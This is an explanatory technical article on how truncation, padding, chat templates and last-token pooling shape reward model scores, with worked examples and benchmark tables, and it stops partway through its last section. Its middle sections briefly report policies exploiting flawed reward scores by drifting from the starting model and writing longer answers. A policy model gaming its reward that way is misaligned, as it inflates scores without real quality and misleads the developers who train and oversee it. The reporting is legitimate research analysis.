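# How truncation and pooling affect reward model scores

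## How a reward model turns text into a score

A reward model is a language model adapted to grade text. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score, representing how good the answer is. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of chatbot training. People choose the better answer from each of many pairs, and developers train the reward model on those choices. They then use its scores to train a second language model, the policy, which writes the answers.

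Before a text gets a score, software formats it, cuts it to a maximum length (truncation), adds blanks if it is short (padding), and selects or combines the vectors the model computes (pooling). These steps determine which parts of an answer can affect the score, regardless of the answer's quality, so they may bias the score.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) prints three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat with the scores one reward model gave them. The correct answer, which explains the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, scores 4.48. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and scores 4.47. The third repeats the wrong answer, adds seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scores 4.66, the highest of the three.

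### From text to a padded batch

A chat model processes a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), in which control tokens mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. A chat template specifies how to insert these control tokens. Templates can differ even between models built on the same base, as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows with two models that mark the user's turn differently. The guide warns that the wrong control tokens make performance drastically worse, and that a program can insert the special tokens twice if it applies the template first and splits the text into tokens later.

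Neither mistake necessarily stops the program, so the reward model can still return a score for text in a format it was not trained on. The risk is greatest when the policy and the reward model come from different model families. The reinforcement learning library verl has a setting that users must turn on in that case.

The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Small differences in the text can change these numbers. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" has one number at the start of a text and another after a space. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts a space before every answer. It also adds an end token, a special token that marks the end of a text, after every answer. The paper reproduces an early OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts and documents the whole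 pipeline, including details that most papers leave out.

Next comes the length limit, where defaults diverge:

- The tokenizers described in Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation* cut nothing unless the user asks. If the user asks without naming a limit, they cut at the model's own maximum.
- The reward model trainer in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, in its 2025 version, allows 1,024 tokens for prompt and answer together and drops longer training examples.
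- verl stops with an error when a prompt is too long.

When a program truncates a text, it usually removes the end by default, as the source code in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2* shows. Unlike an error, this can go unnoticed, because the score of the remaining text looks like any other score.

Graphics processors handle batches of texts as rectangular arrays, so all texts in a batch need the same length. If the first and third cat answers share a batch, the program adds padding tokens to the shorter one. It also passes the model an attention mask, with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token, so that the model can leave the padding out of its computation.

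Padding can go on either side of the text. Hugging Face recommends right padding for GPT-2 because that model numbers positions from the start of the row. Text generation needs left padding because new tokens are added at the right end. RLHF pipelines therefore often use both. Huang and colleagues padded on the right to train their reward models and padded prompts on the left when the policy generated answers, then checked whether switching sides changed the scores. For their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the average score changed by about 0.0005, while scores on the validation data had a standard deviation of about 1.9. This suggests that padding has little effect on scores when the attention mask is correct, although differences in opposite directions could cancel in the average.

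### Why the last position

The model turns the tokens into hidden states, one vector of numbers for each position, and updates them layer by layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position take in information from other positions, in proportions that depend on the content.

Most current reward models start from models with *causal* attention, in which a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. If h_i^(l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l, then

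h_i^(l) = f_l( h_1^(l−1), …, h_i^(l−1) ).

At every layer, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the final hidden state at position i depends only on the first i tokens. The models have this restriction because they were originally trained to predict the next token, which would be trivial if that token were visible.

The second and third cat answers have the same wording up to the word "observed", where one stops and the other continues. In a causal model, all their hidden states up to that word are identical, so the 0.19 gap between their scores must come from what happens after it.

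Developers usually read the score at the last token, a method called last-token pooling, because under causal attention only the last position can draw on the whole text. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) gives this reason for using the last token of each answer without further pooling. In encoder models, an older design, attention runs in both directions, so every position can draw on the whole text. The standard choice for these models, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, is a special classification token. This token normally stands at the start of the text.

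The architecture ensures that information from the opening sentence can reach the last position, but it doesn't guarantee that the information gets there or that it counts as much as information from the closing sentence. For a related reason, *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) combines the final hidden state with the average over the answer, which gives the scoring layer direct access to evidence from every part of the answer.

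Causal attention makes padding on the right fairly safe even without a mask, because the padding comes after every real token and cannot influence any of them. With padding on the left, only the mask prevents the padding from influencing the real tokens.

The program still has to find the last real token. The sample code in Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does this by summing the attention mask and subtracting one, as does *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for studying the inside of reward models. This gives the right position only when the padding is on the right. With padding on the left, the classifier that Sun repaired in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* read an earlier token and returned "silently wrong logits".

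The last step is short. *CRISP* (2026), which trains two reward models to judge cultural propriety, writes it as

r = w · h_last + b.

The program multiplies each number in the last hidden state by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant b. Many models first rescale the hidden state with a normalization layer, as *reward-lens* describes. The formula includes neither the number of tokens nor a sum over them. If such a model gives longer answers higher scores, the last hidden state must contain something that correlates with length, and the weights must convert it into a higher score.

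### What training fixes and what it leaves free

The weights come from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability that a judge would prefer the chosen answer,

P = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimizes the loss

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

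If the correct cat answer (4.48) is chosen and the long wrong one (4.66) is rejected, the score difference is −0.18, the probability that the correct answer is preferred is 0.455, and the loss is 0.787. The loss would be 0.693 if the scores were equal and 0.127 if the correct answer led by two points. Training on this pair would therefore raise the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one's.

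The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert makes this point in general form, and in this example adding 100 points to both scores leaves the loss at 0.787. The constant b cancels for the same reason, so this loss doesn't determine its value. Huang and colleagues set it by hand after training so that human-written reference summaries scored zero on average. Any part of the score that depends only on the prompt also cancels, so a score of 4.66 on one prompt and 3 on another is weak evidence about which answer is better.

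Features that differ between the two answers do not cancel, and length nearly always differs. In the summarization data that Huang and colleagues used, the median chosen answer has 32 tokens and the median rejected answer has 30. The loss has no term that distinguishes useful features from ones that merely correlate with being chosen.

### Where the scores go

Developers use scores in three main ways, and the same error does different amounts of damage in each.

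The least demanding use of a reward model's scores is ranking answers on a benchmark. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Three benchmarks are common in this field. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small factual errors when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. A leading 2024 reward model scored 46.6% in that condition, below the 50% expected from guessing. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Higher scores have been reported since 2024. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the language model Kimi-K3 reaches 93.5% on JudgeBench and 99.7% on RM-Bench in the better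 of two setups, although it works there as a judge and not as a reward model of the kind described here.

On a benchmark, an undeserved bonus of 0.18 for longer answers can change the result only for pairs whose scores would otherwise be within 0.18 of each other. The bonus helps when the longer answer is the correct one, so overall accuracy may hardly change.

Small scoring differences matter more in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The top scores get closer together as N grows. If scores follow a bell curve, two random answers are on average 1.13 standard deviations apart, but the best two out of sixteen are only 0.48 apart. A bonus too small to matter between two random answers can therefore quite often determine which answer wins, and it favors the same kind of answer on every prompt.

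A policy in training is not confined to a fixed set of candidates, so it can learn to write longer if length raises the score. It also moves toward texts unlike those the reward model learned from, where the reward model has to extrapolate, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the penalty is not always enough. In two runs with 1-billion-parameter models, Huang and colleagues saw the policy drift far and collect higher reward, while GPT-3.5, as an outside judge, preferred its summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. For their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the figure was nearly 80%. These runs show how far a policy can exploit a flawed score, but they are not evidence that truncation or pooling caused the flaw.

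*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew toward longer answers in the preference data. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, reports that checks before training often failed to prevent length bias during training. The reward models in that case were generative, meaning they write out a judgement, so a scoring layer on the last hidden state is unlikely to have caused the bias.

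A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will work well in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse policies after training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor whose scores track best-of-N performance well. But they warn against choosing a reward model for RLHF by rank alone, because the outcome of training also depends on whether the policy and reward model share a lineage.

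Reward models may have two biases that affect these scores. The first is length bias, a tendency to score longer answers higher than their quality warrants. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a reward model need not ignore length altogether. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets the more sensible standard that verbosity alone should not make a wrong answer win. The second is a tendency to give content near the end more weight than content near the beginning. Last-token pooling makes this bias plausible but does not prove it exists. In the cat example, the seven extra words make the answer longer, come at the end, and sound informative, so the extra 0.19 points could come from any of the three. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that change one factor at a time.

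## What happens to text that exceeds the length limit

Truncation can remove part of an answer before the reward model scores it. When a text exceeds the length limit, a program can cut the end, cut the beginning, remove whole paragraphs of the prompt, drop the preference pair from the data, or reject the input. The rule determines which parts of the prompt and the two answers the model receives, if any.

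### One preference pair under five rules

Suppose the limit is 512 tokens and the prompt has 300. Answer A has 200 tokens, which brings the total to 500, so it fits. Answer B has 400 tokens, which brings the total to 700, or 188 over the limit, and it contains an error at its 350th token.

| Rule | What the model reads with answer A | What the model reads with answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from the right | Whole prompt, whole answer | Whole prompt, first 212 tokens of the answer |
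| Cut from the left | Whole prompt, whole answer | Last 112 tokens of the prompt, whole answer |
| Remove paragraphs of the prompt | At most 112 tokens of the prompt, whole answer | The same shortened prompt, whole answer |
| Drop the pair | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refuse the input | Whole prompt, whole answer | Nothing |

Right truncation removes B's error, which lies 138 tokens beyond the cut, so the model scores B as if the error did not exist. Truncation can also remove strengths, such as a conclusion that B reaches only in its last paragraph. Whether right truncation favors long answers therefore depends on what their endings contain and on how the model scores text that breaks off mid-sentence. Only experiments that deliberately delete text can determine the latter effect.

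Now take an answer C that matches B for the first 212 tokens and then continues differently. After the cut, B and C are the same text, so they must get the same score, however different their endings are. If B and C form a training pair, training cannot reduce the loss, because its gradient is

∇L = −(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)) · (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected),

and the last bracket is zero when the two inputs are identical. (This assumes that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, is disabled.) The pair takes up computing time and teaches the model nothing.

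Two sampled answers rarely share their first 212 tokens, so such ties mostly affect datasets in which someone made the worse answer by inserting a late error into the better one. Long prompts are a more common cause of ties. If a prompt has 600 tokens, right truncation at 512 removes the entire answer, so every answer to that prompt gets the same score. The program's tie-breaking rule then determines which answer best-of-N sampling selects.

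Truncation can also remove the reason for a label. If a human judge rejected B because of the late error, the reward model is trained on a flawless beginning labelled "rejected". One remaining difference is that B fills all the available space and breaks off, so training may lower the scores of texts that look like this. If the judge had preferred B because it covered more material, the same cut would raise the scores of such texts. Truncation in the training data could therefore create a bias for or against long answers, depending on which ones people tended to choose. This follows from the loss, but the size of the bias has to be measured.

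During policy training, right truncation also caps any reward for length. With this prompt, the reward model receives as many tokens from a 212-token answer as from a 4,000-token one. Text past the cut doesn't affect the score, so the policy is neither rewarded nor penalized for it.

Left truncation keeps B's error but cuts the start of the prompt, so the model scores A against the whole prompt and B against only the prompt's last 112 tokens. If the prompt opens with an instruction to answer in under 150 words, the instruction counts against A but is missing when the model scores B. Left truncation also removes the chat template's opening control tokens.

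Left truncation also stops the part of the score that depends only on the prompt from canceling. Call that part a(x), for a prompt x, and let q(x, y) stand for how well the answer y fits it, so that r(x, y) = a(x) + q(x, y). If x′ is the shortened prompt, the difference between the two scores becomes

r(x, A) − r(x′, B) = [a(x) − a(x′)] + [q(x, A) − q(x′, B)].

The first bracket does not depend on the quality of either answer. Training on preference pairs does not constrain a(x), so the bracket could be large and either positive or negative.

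If the program shortens the prompt once by removing paragraphs, then attaches each answer to the result, the reward model scores two complete answers to the same prompt. However, it no longer has the information in the removed paragraphs. The program also has to know in advance how much room the longer answer needs, or reserve a fixed amount.

Dropping the pair leaves the remaining texts intact, but it discards A along with B and systematically removes long texts from the training data. The model then trains only on texts below the limit and has to extrapolate when it scores longer ones. Refusing to score an input leaves a visible gap in the results instead of a doubtful score. Someone has to decide how to count that gap, and on long inputs this decision can change a benchmark result by almost 30 points.

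### What current software does

Huang and colleagues used paragraph removal in their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization experiment. Their limit of 512 tokens applies to the prompt alone, which consists of a Reddit post with its title and forum name. If the prompt is too long, the program removes everything after the last line break in the post. In the example they print, this shortens a prompt from 519 tokens to 449, removing 70 tokens when the prompt was 7 over the limit.

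The lost paragraph told how the story ended, so nothing in the truncated post supports a summary that mentions the ending. The rest of the post is intact, and so is the cue "TL;DR:" after it, which simple truncation from the right would have removed. The answers have their own space in each row, which holds prompt and answer together and is 638 tokens wide. The longest answer has 169 tokens. A PyTorch code example loads a version of the same comparisons with a limit of 550, so the same data can fit within one program's limit and exceed another's.

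The reward model trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models on preferences, drops examples longer than 1,024 tokens by default. The documentation for version 0.8.6 included neither a default limit nor any mention of dropping examples, but Hugging Face had introduced both by April 2025. In the August 2026 documentation, the default was the same, and the trainer was described as dropping a sample if either of its two answers exceeds the limit. Users can turn off the filter by setting the limit to "None".

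At 1,024 tokens, the pair in the worked example would be kept in full. EasyDeL, another training library, has the same default limit and keeps a pair only if both texts fit. It also filters the evaluation data this way, so the accuracy it reports during training doesn't measure how the model does on longer pairs.

TRL handles long text differently in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy supplies an implicit reward based on how much more likely an answer is under it than under the starting model. According to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*, the DPO trainer joins the prompt and answer and truncates them together, which may remove important tokens at the end. TRL's developers removed the separate limits for prompts and answers, and Hugging Face tells users to filter or shorten their data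 beforehand. Two people who use TRL on the same dataset may therefore lose different evidence, since one may lose whole pairs while the other, using DPO, loses the ends of texts.

The developers themselves have debated which end to cut. In *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* (2026), albertvillanova proposed to abolish the choice and always cut from the right. Another member of the project looked through the code of similar libraries and found left truncation to be rare:

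- torchtune offers it but cuts from the right by default.
- LLaMA-Factory mostly keeps the beginning of the text.
- OpenRLHF leaves the cut to the tokenizer and then overwrites the last token with an end token.
- Axolotl drops overlong pairs in DPO.

This quick survey covered DPO and ordinary fine-tuning, not reward models. Cerebras's fine-tuning software is an exception to the pattern because it prioritizes preserving the response by default. The TRL developers closed the proposal without adopting it, but they agreed that an option to drop overlong examples would be useful.

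The order of truncation and padding matters as much as which side is cut. In version 0.16.0, TRL's DPO trainer could cut from the left after padding the batch on the right. As jdebaer reported in *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, this could leave a short answer with nothing but padding. For example, if a batch is padded to 2,000 positions and one row holds a text of 600 tokens, keeping the last 1,024 positions (977 to 2,000) leaves only padding in that row. The text is well below the limit but disappears because another text in the batch is long. The fault came to light because the program then averaged over an empty set and wrote "not a number" in its log.

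Programs may also shorten text before it reaches the tokenizer. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested judges on records of AI agents using websites. The judges received the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters per step and the final page's content cut to 12,000. Every judge read the same shortened record, so the comparison is fair. But if the proof of success was further down the page, none of them could have seen it.

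These limits are all settings that a user can change, but others come from the model's architecture. BERT, an encoder model from 2018, has learned position vectors for only 512 tokens, so a reward model built on it cannot read more without changes to the model. The tightest limit affects reward models for text-to-image generation. Many of these build on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, which reads at most 77 tokens of text, including a start and an end marker. Here the answer is an image, so only the prompt can be too long. If the program cuts the prompt from the right, the model scores all candidate images against the same shortened prompt, as it would under paragraph removal. If the prompt first mentions an object after the cut, that mention cannot affect the ranking.

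### Missing text and unused text

A judge can fail on a long input even when nothing was cut, because it makes poor use of the text it received. Raising the length limit reduces truncation but does not fix this problem. Benchmark results often mix the two kinds of failure, and when the judge is a generative model, they can also include cases where the program could not interpret the written verdict.

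*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, a benchmark for this setting. It contains 1,900 items from seven kinds of task, including question answering, summarization, code and safety, with inputs from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. 1,000 items are preference pairs, and the other 900 involve ranking two to four answers. Language models wrote the answers, and automatic quality measures determined which was better. To get plausible but worse answers, the researchers sometimes withheld part of the document from the model that wrote them, or mixed in distracting text. A good judge must therefore check an answer against the document rather than rely on its style.

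A pilot study tested four generative models on two kinds of task, with 150 pairs in each of seven length ranges. Below 1K tokens, the best model was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4K, all four models fell below 50%, and they did not recover at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128K.

The fall at 4K was less general on the pairs of the full benchmark. The twelve models that Tang and colleagues tested but had not trained themselves scored between 41% and 75% at 4K, and only three scored below 50%.

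A score of 0% also cannot come from guessing, so either the model preferred the wrong answer every time or it gave no usable verdict. Tang and colleagues attribute scores below the guessing level to badly formatted output. They show examples of such output and of verdicts that contradict the model's own explanation, but do not report how often either occurred.

Measured accuracy gives a lower bound on the share of verdicts that are unusable. If a share v of the verdicts is usable and a share a of those is correct, the measured accuracy is v · a. As long as usable verdicts are at least as good as guessing, a is at least 0.5, so v is at most twice the measured accuracy. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a generative reward model, scored 0.8% at 128K, so at most 1.6% of its verdicts were usable. Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.5% at that length on the full benchmark, so at least 27% of its verdicts were unusable. For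 a model at 45%, the bound is only 10%. Very low scores therefore measure almost nothing about preference, while scores just below 50% could reflect mostly poor judgment or a mixture of poor judgment and unusable verdicts.

An unusable verdict may come from an input that was too long for the model rather than a formatting error. Gemma-2-27B scored 44.0% at 4K, 13.6% at 8K and 0% at 16K and above. Its context window is about 8K tokens, so the zeros most likely come from inputs that did not fit.

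The effect of long inputs is easier to see in reward models that return a number, because they have no output format to break. Tang and colleagues tested two of them. Weighting their results by the number of pairs in each task gives an accuracy of about 72% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 56% for GRM-Llama3-8B. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, a generative model of the same size, gets 56% by the same calculation. Long inputs therefore do not reduce every reward model to guessing. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the output format, because the models also had different training data. We also cannot tell from a score alone whether the model received the whole input.

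The training method that the paper is named after provides further evidence. In the first stage, a strong model judges the answers using only the relevant passages. The researchers then put the rest of the document back and train the smaller model to reach the same judgment on the full text. This stage also teaches the required output format. A second stage trains the smaller model to prefer verdicts that agree with their explanations.

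For Con-J-Qwen2-7B, the average over all lengths rose from 30.7% to 53.1% after the first stage and to 58.4% after the second. In all four generative models for which the paper reports both stages, most of the gain on pairs came from the first. The two models that return a number gained only two to three points on the whole benchmark, compared with 5 to 16 for the generative models. This difference would be expected if much of the original deficit came from format. Tang and colleagues explain the smaller gain differently, saying that these models started higher and need more training data than the study provided.

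Some of the deficit does seem to come from text the models don't use. Tang and colleagues found that attention inside the models was too low on passages that strongly influenced the output and too high on irrelevant ones. Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, but a second result supports the same conclusion. The researchers extended the context window of Con-J-Qwen2-7B from 32K to 128K tokens by two standard methods, one that rescales the position numbers without training and one that fine-tunes on long texts. Both methods helped only somewhat on long inputs, and both clearly lowered accuracy on the short pairs of RewardBench.

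In November 2026, Subramanian published results for newer judges on 243 pairs from the same benchmark, with inputs from 4K to 64K. Most of these judges are decision models, which choose between fixed options and return probabilities without writing text. Like reward models that return a number, they cannot produce a badly formatted verdict, so their missing answers come from refused inputs and failed requests. The table shows the accuracy of five judges in percent. The columns for each length and for all pairs count missing answers as wrong.

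| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | All 243 pairs | Answered pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| d1-ultra | 76.3 | 66.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 45.9 | 73.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 83.1 | 59.3 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 70.4 |

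d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1 score worse than guessing across all 243 pairs, where unanswered pairs count as wrong. Both have 32K-token windows, and they left 92 and 86 pairs unanswered. On the pairs they answered, they were right 74% and 70% of the time. These figures slightly overstate their accuracy, because the answered pairs are shorter and other judges also tend to do better on shorter pairs. Still, the gap of 25 to 28 points between the two measures reflects the models' limited windows. If the service had truncated the inputs without notice, both models would have returned a verdict on every pair, and it would have been impossible to separate the effect of the window from the quality of the judgment.

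Kev-4B has the opposite problem. It accepts up to 65,536 tokens, and the columns by length include only pairs within that limit, so it had the full text each time. Its accuracy still falls from 78.0% at 4K to 59.3% at 8K and 56.1% at 32K. With 59 pairs in each of the 4K and 8K groups, the drop of almost 19 points between them is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Clef-flash, a smaller decision model, has both problems. The service rejected 72 of its inputs as too long, and the model was right on only 43.9% of the rest.

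These results suggest that the 2025 pilot finding reflected the limits of particular models. GPT-5.6 stays near 80% at most lengths, and two other generative judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, reach 73.0% and 71.8% overall. The best generative model in the 2025 study, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 65.5% on pairs, although that study also included 128K inputs. The strongest decision models still lag on long inputs. On five benchmarks with shorter texts, Jev 1.14 is statistically tied with GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but here it trails by 10.5 points. Jev 1.14 answered every pair, so refusals cannot account for the difference.

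The mix of tasks in Long-RewardBench changes along with the length. Of the 140 safety items, 107 fall in the 4K group and none exceed 16K, while questions about a single document make up a large part of the longest group. This may be why Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 81% at 128K but only 61% and 58% at 4K. A fall in accuracy from one length group to another can therefore reflect harder tasks as well as longer texts. To measure the effect of length alone, a test would have to keep the question and the two answers fixed and vary only the amount of surrounding text.

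## What experiments that delete part of the text show

Deletion experiments remove a known part of the text while keeping the prompt and the answers otherwise fixed. Shortening the training data measures how much a reward model can learn from what is left, while shortening the text only at scoring measures how much a normally trained model relies on the missing part. Studies of the two kinds seem to disagree about whether the beginning or the end of a text matters more.

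### Answers shortened in training

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, argue that the opening of an answer often reveals which of two answers is better. In their example, two answers to whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger both state their conclusion in the first sentence and then explain it. To test this, they shortened both answers in every training pair to the same percentage of their length, keeping the beginning. They trained a reward model on each version, starting from Google's small model gemma-2b-it, and measured its pairwise accuracy on RewardBench. They shortened only the training answers, and an appendix explains that the resulting models still score full answers.

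The table gives their results in percent for three sets of preference data.

| Training data | Category | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Chat | 80.73 | 73.18 | 70.39 | 58.66 | 59.78 |
| Skywork | Chat-Hard | 70.39 | 71.05 | 69.74 | 67.76 | 67.32 |
| Skywork | Safety | 82.16 | 80.68 | 79.46 | 81.62 | 80.30 |
| Skywork | Reasoning | 70.43 | 77.69 | 81.01 | 70.64 | 74.50 |
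| Skywork | Total | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | Chat | 79.46 | 80.98 | 80.73 | 78.44 | 76.44 |
| UltraFeedback | Chat-Hard | 60.29 | 64.25 | 63.42 | 59.83 | 59.46 |
| UltraFeedback | Safety | 74.16 | 76.32 | 78.48 | 73.84 | 67.56 |
| UltraFeedback | Reasoning | 70.56 | 69.04 | 66.82 | 68.86 | 56.46 |
| UltraFeedback | Total | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | Chat | 95.53 | 93.02 | 92.87 | 85.74 | 82.91 |
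| RLHFlow | Chat-Hard | 45.17 | 45.61 | 45.06 | 43.23 | 41.27 |
| RLHFlow | Safety | 67.30 | 66.21 | 64.38 | 59.85 | 60.81 |
| RLHFlow | Reasoning | 59.84 | 83.74 | 78.94 | 62.47 | 57.23 |
| RLHFlow | Total | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |

With the Skywork data, the model trained on the first 40% of each answer scored half a point higher than the one trained on full answers. That gain is too small to count as an improvement, because a score near 76% on RewardBench's 2,985 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The gain also appears in the printed totals but not in the plain average of the four categories, which falls from 75.9% to 75.2%. It is safer to conclude that training on the shortened answers did little harm to overall accuracy.

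The gain of 6.2 points with the RLHFlow data is too large to be explained by that kind of sampling error. It comes entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose by 23.9 points while chat and safety fell slightly. The Skywork model trained on the first 40% also improved in reasoning, by 10.6 points, but fell by 10.3 in chat. Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise from the data. But the Skywork reasoning figures rise, fall and rise again as more text is removed, so differences between training runs probably affect the results too.

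Other tests gave similar results. On SHP, a dataset of human-written answers, the total was 70.1% with full answers, 70.6% with the first half and 67.1% with the first quarter, so the pattern also holds for text not written by language models. Within UltraFeedback, average accuracy across four criteria was 88% with full answers and 88.25% with the first half, but only 70.5% with the first tenth. DPO training on half-answers produced a policy with a length-adjusted win rate of 25.2%, about the same as the 24.9% from training on full answers. Training on the first quarter gave 21.1%, slightly below the starting model's 21.5%.

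Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data improves the metrics but "may keep further away from the real-world alignment with human values". They call the problem shallow alignment, meaning that training mostly shapes how an answer begins. They compared a model that other researchers had trained with DPO to its starting model, and found that the next-token probabilities differed most at the beginning of an answer and much less later. A benchmark on which the preferred answer can usually be identified from the openings would not reveal a policy whose answers start well and then go wrong.

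### Why a percentage cut differs from a length limit

Reward model software normally cuts at a fixed number of tokens, not at a percentage. Suppose two answers have m and n tokens, with m greater than n. Keeping a share p of each leaves

p·m > p·n,

so the longer answer is still the longer one. A limit of L tokens per answer leaves

min(m, L) and min(n, L),

which are equal whenever both answers exceed the limit. With answers of 600 and 400 tokens, keeping half leaves 300 and 200, while a limit of 300 leaves 300 of each.

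A reward model trained on Qi and colleagues' shortened data could therefore still learn to prefer longer answers. Some of the accuracy that remained after the cut may come from length rather than the content of the opening. An experiment would have to cut both answers in a pair to the same number of tokens to separate the two.

A fixed limit also affects long answers more than short ones, whereas a percentage cut truncates every answer in the dataset. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 800 stays whole, one of 1,200 loses a sixth and one of 4,000 loses three quarters. The longest answers lose the largest share of their text, and in the table above accuracy drops clearly once only a third or a quarter remains.

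Finally, a length limit usually applies during scoring as well, but these reward models scored full answers. The study therefore does not show that a fixed limit is harmless, even one that removes less than half of the text on average.

### Solutions shortened at scoring

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four existing reward models for mathematics, removing text only during scoring. Three were process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately, and the researchers used the final step's score. The fourth was an outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole solution. Both kinds estimate whether a solution is correct and are not trained to predict which of two answers people prefer.

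One experiment measured |r − r*|, the absolute difference between a solution's score with its full text and its score after a deletion. It used 32 sampled solutions per question and the smallest reward model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and GaoKao-2023-En. Removing all the steps, leaving only the final answer, changed scores most on every dataset, particularly MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Removing the last half of the steps often changed scores more than removing the first half. Removing the question generally changed them least.

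Changing the question affected scores more than removing it did. Pairing a solution with a different question changed scores moderately, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed scores more. Both effects were especially visible on GSM8K, a set of word problems.

Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of deletions on best-of-N sampling, on MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over these four datasets. (The averages are recalculated from the results for each dataset, because two of the printed averages do not match them.)

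| Reward model | N | No reward model | Full text | Question removed | First half of steps removed | Last half of steps removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama outcome, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama process, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

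For the three process reward models, removing the last half of the steps lowered accuracy about one point more than removing the first half. For the outcome reward model, removing the first half lowered it slightly more. These differences are small compared with the noise. A result near 85% on the 500 problems of MATH500 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and with eight candidates, accuracy with the smallest reward model was higher without the last half (87.0%) than with the full text (84.6%). The results also differ by dataset. With the 7B model and 16 candidates, removing the last half lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on OlympiadBench but only 0.4 on MATH500, where removing the first half lowered it by 1.4.

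The last half of a solution normally contains the final answer, so a larger loss from removing that half may show that the final answer matters, not that the reward model gives extra weight to late positions in general.

A wrong question had a much clearer effect. It wiped out the whole benefit of both Llama reward models, leaving results slightly worse than with no reward model. Removing the question lowered results by only two to three points. This is probably because a solution repeats enough of the problem for the model to judge it without the question, whereas a question that contradicts the solution misleads the model. A small drop when the question is missing is therefore not evidence that a reward model ignores the question when it is there.

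### Prompts shortened at scoring

Chat prompts can be much longer than a mathematics question because they include the earlier conversation. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Fudan University, ByteDance and Nanjing University, removed increasing amounts of text from the start of such prompts. The study trained its reward model normally on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, so it also deleted text only at scoring.

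| Share of the prompt removed | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.88% |
| 90% | 68.48% |
| 97% | 61.84% |

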